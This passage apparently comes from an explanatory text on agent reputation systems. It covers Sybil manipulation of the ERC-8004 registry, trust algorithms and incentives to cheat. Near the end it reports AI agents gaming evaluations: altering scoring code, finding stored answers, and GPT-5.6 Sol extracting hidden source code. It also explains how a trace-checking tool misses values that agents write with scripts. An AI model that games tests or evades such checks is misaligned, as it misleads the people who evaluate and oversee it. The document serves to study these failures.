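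Xiong and colleagues collected all registrations (173,473 agents) and feedback (about 155,000 entries) on the three chains up to 13 May 2026. To find reviewers that one party might control, they grouped those whose first funding led back to the same account and flagged them as Sybils. A new wallet can't pay transaction fees until someone sends it currency, and an operator that opens a hundred wallets may well fund them all from one source.

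| Chain | Feedback entries | Reviewers flagged | Feedback flagged | Rated agents with no other feedback | Median cost of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 73.5% of 618 | 41.4% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BSC | 29,444 | 59.2% of 76 | 96.3% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 122,798 | 90.6% of 3,073 | 92.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues recomputed the scores of agents that had both flagged and unflagged feedback, leaving out the flagged part. On Ethereum, the median fall was 11.0 points among all 164 such agents, and 15.9 points among the 144 that looked most like agents someone could hire because they had a valid registration file and declared a service. On BSC, removing the flagged feedback raised the median score by 9.1 points, and on Base it made almost no difference. Flagged feedback therefore typically inflated scores on Ethereum, but not on the other two chains.

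Scores are very easy to change. Among agents with ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each chain needed only one more rating of 100, which an operator could easily post, to bring its average to at least 90. The registry's averaging function is even easier to manipulate, because it accepts values far outside that scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries with an average of 99.9, and a competitor could just as easily bring that average down to zero by posting a single entry of about −155,000.

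The ERC-8004 specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and it leaves filtering to whoever uses the feedback. That is defensible, but it relies on systems for rating reviewers, which Xiong and colleagues found didn't exist yet. They also found little money to steal so far, since the median agent on Base with attributable payments had received $0.70.

### How far to trust the flags

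A shared source of funds doesn't prove shared control, because two strangers who buy their first currency from the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchange wallets, and they give no false-positive rate. The share of flagged reviewers is therefore better read as an estimate of how many might be connected than as a count of frauds.

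Reviewers that one party controls may still be honest. On BSC, a single account had funded 20 reviewers, which wrote 21,863 entries about 312 agents. Those entries made up roughly three-quarters of all feedback on the chain, and nearly three-quarters of them gave a score of 70. An operator that wanted to promote its own agents would probably have chosen a higher score. A company running automatic tests might produce the same pattern. Its ratings could then be sincere, but they would still represent one opinion rather than 20.

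Other groups are harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. A rule that excludes contracts as funders would miss this group unless someone traced the money further. An operator that knows the rule can also evade the method by funding each wallet from a different source.

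Feedback on Base that claimed proof of payment was flagged as often as feedback with no evidence, 92.6 percent of the time in both cases. Only 0.6 percent of entries claimed such proof, and the registry doesn't check these claims. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring a verifiable payment or task for each entry, which would stop reviewers from inventing transactions but wouldn't prevent self-dealing, because an operator that pays itself makes a real payment.

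### The price that honest newcomers pay

Registries could make new names less useful by treating newcomers worse. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 why this is hard to avoid when pseudonyms are easy to replace. In their model, players in a large population repeatedly meet at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

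If established players trust a newcomer as much as each other, cheating has no lasting penalty, because a cheat can return as a newcomer under a new identity. Newcomers therefore have to "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment until they have built up a history. They must lose at least as much from this treatment as a player can gain by cheating once. Honest newcomers are treated the same way, since nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

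Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation, assuming that players have finite lives and occasionally make mistakes. If players never made mistakes, they could cooperate with every newcomer and threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single betrayal, but when players do make mistakes, one would soon trigger that punishment.

They also considered ways to spare newcomers. An entry fee makes each new name expensive but also keeps out honest people who expect to earn little. Alternatively, a trusted body could issue each person one free pseudonym that can't be replaced, using cryptography so that it doesn't learn which pseudonym belongs to whom. For agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, because an operator can copy an agent for free, but an operator that can register a new company cheaply could still get another pseudonym.

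The furniture maker already requires a larger deposit from agents that score below 90. This requirement ends after eight good jobs, and an operator with friendly customer accounts can supply all eight itself. The larger deposit deters operators from abandoning a bad record for a new identity only if they can't end the requirement by trading with themselves.

### Which reputation functions resist Sybil identities

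In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied which reputation formulas can resist self-dealing. They represented a reputation system as a graph, in which each identity is a point and each rating is an arrow from one identity to another. A reputation function turns the graph into a score for every point. The function is Sybil-proof if nobody can raise their score by adding identities and drawing arrows between them.

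No symmetric function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if it scores identities using only the pattern of ratings among them, without treating any identity specially. Suppose an attacker copies the entire graph, replacing each real participant with a Sybil. The copy of the most trusted participant then has the same pattern of ratings around it as the original. A symmetric function must give both the same score, so the attacker controls an identity tied for the top score.

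The proof assumes that identities are free to create and that the function uses only the ratings. Under those assumptions, no formula can produce a public score that treats all identities alike and also resists Sybils, so someone has to choose a starting point for trust.

Cheng and Friedman showed that asymmetric functions can be Sybil-proof if they measure trust along paths from a chosen starting point and an attacker can't increase that trust by lengthening or splitting a path. One example is maximum flow, which treats each arrow as a pipe of limited capacity and scores an agent by how much trust can flow to it from the starting point. If the pipes from honest participants to Porter's operator can carry 20 units in total, none of the operator's identities can receive more than 20, however many there are.

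But Porter might still improve its rank. Suppose the furniture maker trusts Porter with 1 unit and a rival with 0.5, and Porter also passes 1 unit on to the rival. The rival then has a flow of 1.5 and ranks first. If Porter withdraws its endorsement, the rival drops to 0.5 and Porter ranks first without gaining any trust. A relying party that always hires the top agent would therefore reward Porter for withholding an honest recommendation.

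### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, starts from a short list of pre-trusted peers. Each participant divides its trust among those that have served it well, and the algorithm repeatedly passes trust along these links until the amounts settle. In each round, a fixed share a of all trust returns to the pre-trusted peers:

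trust of j = (1 − a) × Σ (trust of i × share that i gives to j) + a × pⱼ

Here pⱼ is j's portion of the trust that returns to the list, and it is zero for anyone who isn't on it.

The list matters because a group of Sybils can keep passing trust among themselves. Suppose honest participants give such a group 1 percent of their trust, and the group gives none back. If a, the share of trust returned to the list at each step, is zero, the group eventually absorbs all the trust in the network. If a is 0.15 and only honest peers are on the list, the group ends up with about 5.4 percent, regardless of how many identities it has. If the algorithm instead returned trust equally to everyone, 900 Sybils among 1,000 identities would hold at least 90 percent of it, even if no honest participant had rated them.

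Pre-trusted peers limit the damage but don't make EigenTrust Sybil-proof. An agent that used to pass its trust on to others can send it all to one Sybil, which sends it back. If a = 0.15, where a is the weight given to pre-trusted peers, this multiplies the agent's own trust by 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6, provided none of the trust it used to pass on came back to it. And if a pre-trusted peer turns dishonest, it can direct trust to any peer it chooses.

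### When cheating and starting again pays

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) ask when an agent should keep a good reputation and when it should exploit it for profit. In their model, a reputation has a level, F, and a maturity, M, which reflects how much evidence supports it. Together, F and M determine v, the value of the business customers entrust to the agent each period.

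An honest agent earns a fee f on that business and keeps its reputation. A cheat takes a share θ of it once, pays a cost κ to start again, and continues with the small amount of business, v₀, that a new identity attracts. Income in the next period counts for only β times as much as income now. Gatta and colleagues obtain a simple formula for the case in which reputations barely change from one period to the next. Without a deposit, and if the new identity then stays honest, cheating pays when

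θv − κ + βfv₀/(1 − β) > fv/(1 − β)

The left side adds what the cheat takes, the cost of restarting, and the future fees under the new name. The right side is the value of all the fees the agent would earn by staying honest.

Their baseline numbers are θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and κ = 0.05, with v₀ = 0.01 and v at most 1. For Porter, suppose a period is a month and v = 1 stands for €100,000 of bookings. The operator can keep 6 percent of the customers' money and pass the rest on to hauliers, or it can run off with 70 percent of one month's money. Starting again costs €5,000, and the new agent starts with €1,000 of bookings a month.

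| Monthly bookings | Staying honest, β = 0.90 | Cheating, β = 0.90 | Staying honest, β = 0.95 | Cheating, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | €18,000 | €16,540 | €36,000 | €17,140 |
| €50,000 | €30,000 | €30,540 | €60,000 | €31,140 |
| €100,000 | €60,000 | €65,540 | €120,000 | €66,140 |

If a euro next month is worth 90 cents today, cheating is profitable once Porter handles more than about €44,600 a month. At 95 cents, it is never profitable. An operator that expects to close soon is therefore more dangerous than one that plans to stay in business, even if their agents have identical records.

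When β is 0.90, a better reputation makes cheating more attractive, because larger bookings increase what Porter can steal by more than they increase the fees it would lose. This happens whenever θ(1 − β) is greater than f. The agent with the strongest motive to cheat on its next job can then be one with a high score, even if that score accurately reflects its past jobs.

Discounts for high scores can make this worse. SwarmScore V1 holds back 44 percent of a payment for an agent at 700 points and 25 percent for one at 938 or above. If a cheat can keep whatever the marketplace has released, θ rises from 0.56 at 700 points to 0.75 at 938. With the other numbers unchanged and β at 0.90, cheating is never profitable at 700 points, but at 938 it is profitable above about €29,700 a month.

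A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats makes cheating less profitable. With β at 0.90, a deposit of 10 percent of monthly bookings, at a cost of 3 percent a month in lost returns, would make honesty more profitable than cheating at every volume up to €100,000. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits also make honest work less profitable. In a version of the model where agents are always honest, a larger deposit never increases the effort they put into quality and may reduce it.

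These thresholds shouldn't be applied directly to a real market. Gatta and colleagues picked the numbers as a baseline for their simulations, and their model leaves out chance and dishonest reviewers. The simple formula also ignores what good work costs and assumes that a new identity never grows. Both simplifications may make staying honest look better for an established agent than it is.

A cheating agent doesn't have to change its identity. In one set of simulations, cheating generally benefited an agent in more situations when it could keep its old identity with a somewhat lower score than when it had to start over. Keeping the old identity may be the better choice for the agent when a long history makes the formula slow to react, as in SuperLocalMemory.

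### Limiting what a reputation can put at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a system for markets such as those built on ERC-8004, where some agents will cheat. The system limits how much honest agents can lose by giving each trust relationship a capacity in money. A payment goes through only if paths from the payer to the payee have enough free capacity, and it reserves that capacity until the payer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases the capacity, while bad feedback uses it up permanently.

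In their example, honest agents extend two links to a dishonest one, each with a capacity of 10. The dishonest agent creates four Sybils and gives the links among them capacities as high as 1,000. Every payment from an honest agent must still cross one of the first two links, so the honest agents can never have more than 20 at risk at once. This is the maximum-flow idea applied to payments. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 Sybils, losses stayed within the limit, and approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

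A dishonest buyer could also attack the network by paying honest agents and then complaining, which would use up capacity that others need. AgentValve therefore requires buyers to gain entry by paying honest agents, and it limits the length of each path. If paths have at most four links, for instance, an attacker can destroy at most three euros of capacity between honest agents for each euro it has paid them.

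The limit on losses depends on honest agents extending trust carefully. If Porter serves them well for a year and they raise its capacity to €100,000, it can steal up to €100,000. Like EigenTrust, AgentValve also needs an initial set of honest participants from whom trust spreads. A new provider can buy its first link from one of them, which amounts to the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick discussed. For the furniture maker, the main benefit would be that Porter couldn't increase the amount at risk by inventing customers.

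### Pooling many agents' ratings

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a shared store in which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used, so the scored agent does not keep its own records. Each score is a beta reputation that starts at 0.5, and each rating loses half its weight every three days. Cairn also reports how much evidence supports a score and pulls scores with little evidence towards 0.5, so a single rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458.

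Chard and colleagues tested the scoring rule in simulations with several types of dishonest agent. Some, which they call slanderers, gave every other agent a zero. While slanderers were a minority, the system almost never classified an honest agent as bad. As they approached half the population, it began to misclassify nearly all honest agents. Groups whose members praised each other and condemned everyone else also went undetected once they were no longer a minority. In both cases the change was sudden, so a pool of ratings that is close to failing may still seem reliable.

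A majority is a weak safeguard where identities are cheap. At the median price on Base, it would cost about $330 to post as many entries as the chain's whole feedback record contains. Cairn requires raters to have a key to write, so its protection depends partly on how hard it is for one operator to get many keys.

The simulations also showed that avoiding badly rated agents can make liars harder to detect. Cairn identified the liars almost perfectly when agents chose partners at random, but detection nearly collapsed when they refused to deal with anyone rated below 0.5, because nobody was producing new evidence about the agents they avoided.

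Old evidence loses weight quickly. Under Cairn's published formula, an agent with twenty ratings of zero scores about 0.10, but after twelve days without new ratings its score rises back to 0.44. Porter's operator could get most of the benefit of a new name by switching the agent off for two weeks.

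## Whether a higher score means better conduct

Suppose two of Porter's competitors, Carter and Drover, each did 100 jobs in the spring, succeeded at 70 and logged all 100. In the summer, each record shows 70 successes and 10 failures, so both recorded success rates have risen from 70 percent to 87.5 percent. Carter did 80 jobs that summer, and its success rate actually improved. Drover did 100 jobs and failed 30, as before, but its operator left 20 of the failures out of the record.

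Carter's and Drover's scores both rose, but only Carter's conduct improved, so Drover's rise reflects gaming. Their summer records contain the same counts, and even a witnessed log wouldn't show which of them had improved.

### Splitting a rise into its parts

Most real cases will probably be mixtures. Suppose Porter's recorded rate also rises from 70 to 87.5 percent, and we can see everything Porter did.

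| | Easy routes | Hard routes | All jobs | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 90 of 100 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Summer | 161 of 175 (92%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 189 of 225 (84%) | 189 of 216 (87.5%) |

Porter got a little better at both kinds of route. It also took a larger share of easy ones, and its operator left out 9 of the 36 failures. To separate these effects, we can ask how Porter would have done in the summer with the spring's mix of routes, half easy and half hard. The answer is the average of 92 and 56, or 74 percent. The rise then splits into

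conduct (74 − 70) + task mix (84 − 74) + recording (87.5 − 84) = 4 + 10 + 3.5 = 17.5 points

The result depends on which task mix we hold fixed. With the summer's mix, Porter's spring success rates would have produced 81.1 percent, so conduct accounts for 2.9 points of the increase and task mix for 11.1. Both calculations are correct. The furniture maker should use the mix it plans to ship, and if it has only hard routes, the relevant improvement is 6 points.

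The task-mix part isn't necessarily gaming, because an agent that stops accepting routes it can't handle spares its customers some failed deliveries.

### What a sample of 100 tasks can show

The furniture maker sees only the two recorded rates, 70 and 87.5 percent. To learn more, it could pay an evaluator to give Porter 100 tasks with the same mix of routes as in the spring and check every result. The operator must not influence which tasks the evaluator picks, and Porter must not be able to tell the test tasks from ordinary jobs.

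If Porter succeeds at 74 of them, the best estimate is that conduct accounts for 4 of the 17.5 points, and task mix and recording together account for the other 13.5. To separate the effects of task mix and recording, the furniture maker would also need the true outcomes of Porter's ordinary summer jobs.

Even the 4 points are uncertain. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in such a sample, is

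√(0.74 × 0.26 / 100) = 0.044

or 4.4 points, which is more than the apparent improvement. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 65 to 83 percent, so Porter may have improved by 13 points, not at all, or even got 5 points worse. To put a 4-point improvement two standard errors above zero, the evaluator would need about 480 tasks. That assumes the spring rate is known exactly. If the evaluator had to estimate it from a sample too, it would need about 1,000 tasks in each season.

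The same 100 tasks are enough to show that Porter's conduct didn't improve by the full 17.5 points. An agent with a true success rate of 87.5 percent on such tasks would get 74 or fewer right in less than one in a thousand samples of this size. A small sample can therefore reveal a badly inflated score, but confirming a modest improvement requires a large one.

### Rules that expect manipulation

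A relying party could also assume that agents will manipulate their scores and allow for it in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies how to do this. Its opening example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose its students. But once parents know the rule, they can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

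Hardt and colleagues describe a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Contestant sees the rule and changes those features whenever acceptance is worth more than the money or effort required. Jury knows how much each change requires, so it can choose the rule that will be most accurate after Contestant has responded.

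Suppose the smaller deposit is worth €100 to every operator, and each false point costs an operator €20 in work and risk. Operators will then fake up to five points. If the furniture maker wants agents with a true score of at least 90, it should demand 95, because only operators whose agents meet that standard will find it worthwhile to reach the new threshold. Lovén and Tarkoma's approval rule similarly accepted reports of 0.7 to find agents at 0.4. But an operator whose agent has a true score of 91 and who refuses to fake anything will miss out on the smaller deposit.

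Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute nearly optimal rules when the costs have a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For arbitrary costs, they proved that no efficient method can even approximate the best rule, under standard assumptions. They tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little.

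The approach has two weaknesses as a test of agents' logs. First, if operators can leave out failures without effort or penalty, every operator can reach any threshold, and raising it achieves nothing. Second, Hardt and colleagues measure accuracy against Contestant's original features, so the model doesn't allow for someone who improves in response to the rule. Carter's summer would count as the same sort of change as Drover's.

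### Making good work the cheapest way to score

People sometimes respond to a scoring rule as the evaluator hoped. A teacher, for example, wants an exam to make students study, not cheat. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when a scoring rule can encourage responses like studying instead of ones like cheating. In their model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator can't see the effort, only features such as exam and homework marks, which it combines into a score.

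Suppose Porter's score combines the successes in its log with confirmations from its customers. An hour spent making deliveries more reliable raises each measure by 2 points. An hour spent doctoring the log raises only the log measure, by 3 points, and an hour spent pestering customers for favourable confirmations raises only the confirmation measure, also by 3.

If the score depends on the log alone, an hour of doctoring it adds 3 points and an hour of good work adds 2. If both measures count equally, good work still adds 2 points an hour, but either trick adds 1.5. Good work adds at least as many points per hour as either trick whenever each measure has between a third and two thirds of the weight.

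Kleinberg and Raghavan's general test is how much trickery it would take to replace one hour of good work. Here, it would take 2/3 of an hour of doctoring and 2/3 of an hour of pestering. The total, 4/3 hours, is more than an hour, so some set of weights makes good work the best choice. If an hour of doctoring added 10 points instead of 3, the total would be 2/10 + 2/3, or about 0.87 hours. That is less than an hour, so no set of weights would make the operator do any good work.

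A more complicated formula wouldn't help. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a weighted sum can induce any effort that another formula can, provided that formula never lowers the score when a measure rises. Where weighted sums fail, the relying party has to find other measures or make the tricks harder. For a log that takes almost no effort to doctor, the first term in the test shrinks to zero. Good work can then be the best strategy only if it raises customers' confirmations at least as fast as pestering does and the score gives almost no weight to the log.

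The proof does not cover formulas that treat a suspiciously good value as a bad sign, for instance by sending every perfect record to an auditor. It also assumes that operators respond optimally and that the evaluator knows how much each activity raises each measure. The furniture maker probably wouldn't know this, because an operator is unlikely to disclose how many points an hour of doctoring records adds.

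### Causes and symptoms of good work

The evaluator also has to know which activities count as good work, and the causal variant of Goodhart's law applies here. Suppose agents that send customers hourly updates have fewer failed deliveries. Rewarding updates will improve deliveries if the updates prevent failures, but will only produce more messages if careful operators tend both to send updates and to avoid failures. The records might show the same correlation in either case.

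Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use this difference to define improvement. For a scoring rule f and a quality Y that the evaluator cares about,

I(f) = average Y after agents respond to f − average Y before

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise they say it encourages gaming.

They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement must also be able to discover causes. Suppose we know that either updates directly cause successful deliveries or successful deliveries directly cause updates, but not which. We ask the designer for a rule that rewards success in a setting where agents can change only their updates. If the designer finds a rule that works, updates must cause success, and if the designer correctly reports that no such rule exists, success must cause updates. By repeating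 this for every linked pair, we could find the direction of every cause, which we generally can't learn from observational data.

The proof requires that whenever one thing causes another, some change to the first raises the average of the second. This condition can fail if the cause is as likely to do harm as good. Miller and colleagues show that it holds in a large family of standard models.

They point out that the result doesn't prove that designing good incentives is impossible, since experiments can reveal causes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes earlier methods for learning causes, either by observing how people respond to successive rules or by using the published rules as a kind of natural experiment. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), the decision-maker uses people's strategic responses to find out which features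 matter. The furniture maker could reward updates from a randomly chosen half of its agents and see whether their trucks arrive more often than the others'. It would have to check the arrivals itself, because the operators' logs might improve the way Drover's did.

Conduct affects the record, but doctoring an entry doesn't change the conduct it describes. Even so, a score based on the record can encourage good conduct. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule uses only a symptom of quality and still encourages improvement, because raising the quality and the symptom together is easier than faking the symptom alone. Similarly, a score computed from delivery records can reward good work if making a delivery is an easier way to get a "completed" entry than inventing one.

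Their definition can also count a harmless change as gaming. Suppose Porter's code wrongly logs a failure whenever a customer cancels, and the operator fixes the bug. Porter's score rises and becomes more accurate, although Porter's conduct hasn't changed. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

### Nursing homes that report their own falls

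This theory does not show how much of a real score comes from recording, but American nursing homes provide some evidence, because they report many of the facts on which the government rates them. When a resident falls and is badly hurt, staff must enter the fall in a federal assessment. A public website uses those entries to show how common such falls are at each home. If the resident goes to hospital, the hospital also sends a claim to Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The hospital writes the claim to get paid and has no stake in the home's rating.

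*Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) compared the two sources for 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017. The homes had reported 60.0 percent of the 98,669 hospital stays for major falls among long-term residents. The table compares the homes that reported the smallest share of their falls with those that reported the largest.

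| | Homes reporting less than half of their falls | Homes reporting at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Number of homes | 3,928 | 3,813 |
| Share of falls reported | 33.0% | 94.3% |
| Hospital stays for falls per 100 residents, from claims | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published fall measure (lower is better) | 2.63 | 3.71 |
| Stars for quality, largely self-reported | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Stars for inspections | 2.69 | 2.84 |
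| Stars for staffing, from payroll data | 2.98 | 3.21 |

The homes that reported least had 29 percent fewer falls according to the website, but only about 8 percent fewer according to the hospital claims. They also had more stars for quality, the rating that depended largely on their own reports, and fewer stars for inspections and staffing.

A more recent report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), found much the same for the year to June 2023. The homes failed to report 18,369 of the 42,236 falls that put a resident in hospital. For-profit homes failed to report 45 percent and government-owned homes 33 percent. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported their falls, and HHS OIG concludes that low published rates probably reflect missing reports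 more than safe care.

Neither study establishes a motive. HHS OIG didn't investigate why homes failed to report. A home may not know how serious a fall was when it fills in the form, though it should correct the form later. Sanghavi and Chen found that in states where homes reported more of their falls, homes tended to report fewer of their pressure ulcers, which a simple division into honest and dishonest homes wouldn't predict.

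Both studies show that a better score can mostly reflect worse reporting. But they compare homes with one another and don't follow changes in a home's score, so they can't show how much of any one home's rise came from conduct. They also cover only falls that led to a hospital stay, so HHS OIG couldn't calculate what the published rates should have been.

### Surgeons who can choose their patients

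A patient's death is much harder to leave out of a record than a fall. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rate after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that the adjustment misses and decline to operate.

In 2003 David Dranove and three colleagues published a study of what happened. They used Medicare data from 1987 to 1994 to compare the two states with others that had no such report cards. They also compared bypass patients, whom surgeons can choose, with everyone admitted for a heart attack, whom they can't. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital care in the year before admission. If report cards made surgeons avoid risky patients, bypass patients should have become healthier relative to heart-attack patients in general.

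The study found this, but it also found that the sickest patients became more likely to go to the hospitals best equipped to treat them. Overall, report cards still led to more spending and worse outcomes, particularly for sicker patients, and the study concludes that they reduced welfare at least in the short run.

New York's adjusted death rates among bypass patients fell in those years. Some of the fall may have come from better care, because poor hospitals had a reason to improve, but these rates leave out patients who never had the operation. Dranove and his colleagues included all heart-attack patients, so they also counted the people surgeons turned away. The equivalent for Porter would be to follow every customer who asked it for a truck, including those it refused.

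### What carries over to software agents

The nursing-home studies worked because another organisation had recorded the same events for its own reasons. Porter's deliveries also produce records elsewhere, such as hauliers' invoices. An investigator could compare these with Porter's log without asking the operator for anything, but only for events that both sides record.

Operators may have more room to misreport than nursing homes do. A home needs a licence, inspectors visit it about once a year, and federal rules define the falls it must report. Even so, homes left out about two falls in five. Porter's operator faces no inspection and decides for itself what counts as a job. But software can log every job automatically, so an honest operator doesn't depend on busy staff to fill in forms. It is therefore hard to predict whether agents' logs would be more or less complete than nursing homes'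 reports.

Surgeons' choice of patients has a more direct parallel among agents, which can also decline difficult work. This is easier to correct for in agents, because an evaluator can give a hundred copies of Porter the same route, while a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient a hundred times. The result will go out of date faster than a surgeon's record, since the operator can replace the model behind Porter overnight.

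### Agents that cheat in the evaluation

An independent test helps only if the agent can't game that test too. In November 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected examples of agents gaming tests. Some changed the code that scored them or found the stored answers. Others looked up benchmark answers on the internet. When the evaluator Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, performance fell by about 15 percent. Agents fixing old software bugs searched the project's history for the later repair. Researchers also made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, and some leading models cheated on them in most cases.

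NIST counts an agent's solution as cheating if it went against the evaluator's intention, even if the agent broke no explicit rule or didn't know better. A result obtained that way may not carry over to ordinary work, so the definition is sensible for a relying party. If Porter passes a routing test by finding the answer file, the furniture maker's pallets are no safer, whatever Porter understood about the rules.

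The decision about what to count as cheating can affect a score more than anything else. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

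| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest of the three estimates is more than twenty times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success measures how often the model satisfies the scoring code. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It may also bias the estimate, because a model might well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

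A furniture maker that wants to know how often Porter will do a job properly should prefer the first method. A regulator worried about what a model could do might want to know the range. Porter's operator made a similar, smaller choice when deciding how to log the late truck.

METR's independence also had limits. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

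### Tracing whether an agent earned its answer

One way to catch such cases is to look at how an agent reached its answer. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this with the files benchmarks already save. The software uses the reference answer, which the agent never saw, to find the values in the agent's output that earned credit. It then searches the run's record for the source of each value and gives the value one of four labels.

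| Label | Where the value appears |
|---|---|
| Derived | In the output of a command that the agent executed |
| Given | In the prompt or a file that the agent read |
| Typed | In text that the agent wrote by hand |
| Ungrounded | Nowhere in the run |

A correct value with no computation behind it doesn't automatically count against the agent. The software also looks for admissions of copying or inventing results, and a language model examines the unclear cases. If the task allowed a direct answer, the value is acceptable. Otherwise, the software calls the run "gamed" if there is strong evidence of copying or if the model votes against the agent at least two times out of three.

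Sediqin and colleagues applied this to five models on 97 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The share of gamed runs ranged from 10.3 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 50.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among runs that the benchmark had passed, 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22 and 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 were gamed. The team checked all 49 of GPT-5.6 Sol's gamed verdicts by hand and upheld every one. They caution that "gamed" means only that they found no traceable computation, which doesn't prove that the agent intended to cheat.

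The method usually misses invented values when code writes them. In a test, researchers inserted correct answers into runs that the software had cleared. It caught 36 of 38 when nothing in the run accounted for the value, but only 2 of 45 when executed code had written it. An agent can therefore evade the check by putting an invented number in a short script and running it. The published rates may miss many such cases, and an agent that learned how the check works could easily produce more.

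Tracing is one of the system's four checks. The others grade the saved output again, compare the agent's claim of success with the new grade, and repeat the task five times to see whether the result is stable. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (22.6 percent) satisfied all four. Some of the other 65 failed because the software couldn't run the grader again, and others because the agent did worse on a later attempt, so failing a check doesn't prove fraud. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes satisfied the checks, and unstable results were the main reason for rejection.

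One case failed two of the checks. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for annotating genetic variants by copying the answer it was supposed to compute, which was already in the prompt. The benchmark's grader confirmed the result. In five more attempts, the agent scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

Tracing Porter's record would mean finding out where each "completed" came from. An entry has a source that someone can check if Porter copied it from the haulier's system after the truck arrived, but not if Porter or its logging code simply wrote the word. The blind spot would be serious here because Porter's operator controls the code and could make it print "completed" at any time, so the investigator would need the haulier's own copy.

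The same checks can find signs of improvement. On Terminal-Bench, the share of passes that survived the checks rose from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 37.8 percent for its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, which also made fewer false claims of success. Only the drop in false claims was clearly larger than chance would explain. The runs also came from public submissions whose settings Sediqin and colleagues didn't control.

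### When reputation does change conduct

Although the evidence so far gives many reasons to distrust a rising score, there is also evidence that reputation systems can make people behave better, which is part of their purpose. In one field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reforms that made pollution audits more truthful also led factories to pollute less.

Siyue Ren and colleagues reported a similar effect among AI agents in 2025. In their system, RepuNet, language-model agents play games in which each can gain by exploiting the others. The agents form opinions of one another through direct dealings and gossip, and they can cut ties with partners they distrust. Cooperation collapsed without the reputation system but lasted when agents used it, and exploitative agents then ended up isolated.

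This counts against the view that scores only encourage gaming. An agent that expects its partners to remember a betrayal has a reason not to betray them, and the experiments suggest that language-model agents can respond to it. But part of the effect may come from changes in who deals with whom. If cooperative agents stop dealing with exploitative ones, the share of cooperative encounters rises even if no agent behaves any better. This resembles Porter's move to easier routes, although it also protects the cooperative agents.

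The reputations in RepuNet also came from partners who had experienced the agents' conduct firsthand. The experiments therefore support the idea that agents may behave better when others report on them, but they provide little evidence about agents that report on themselves.

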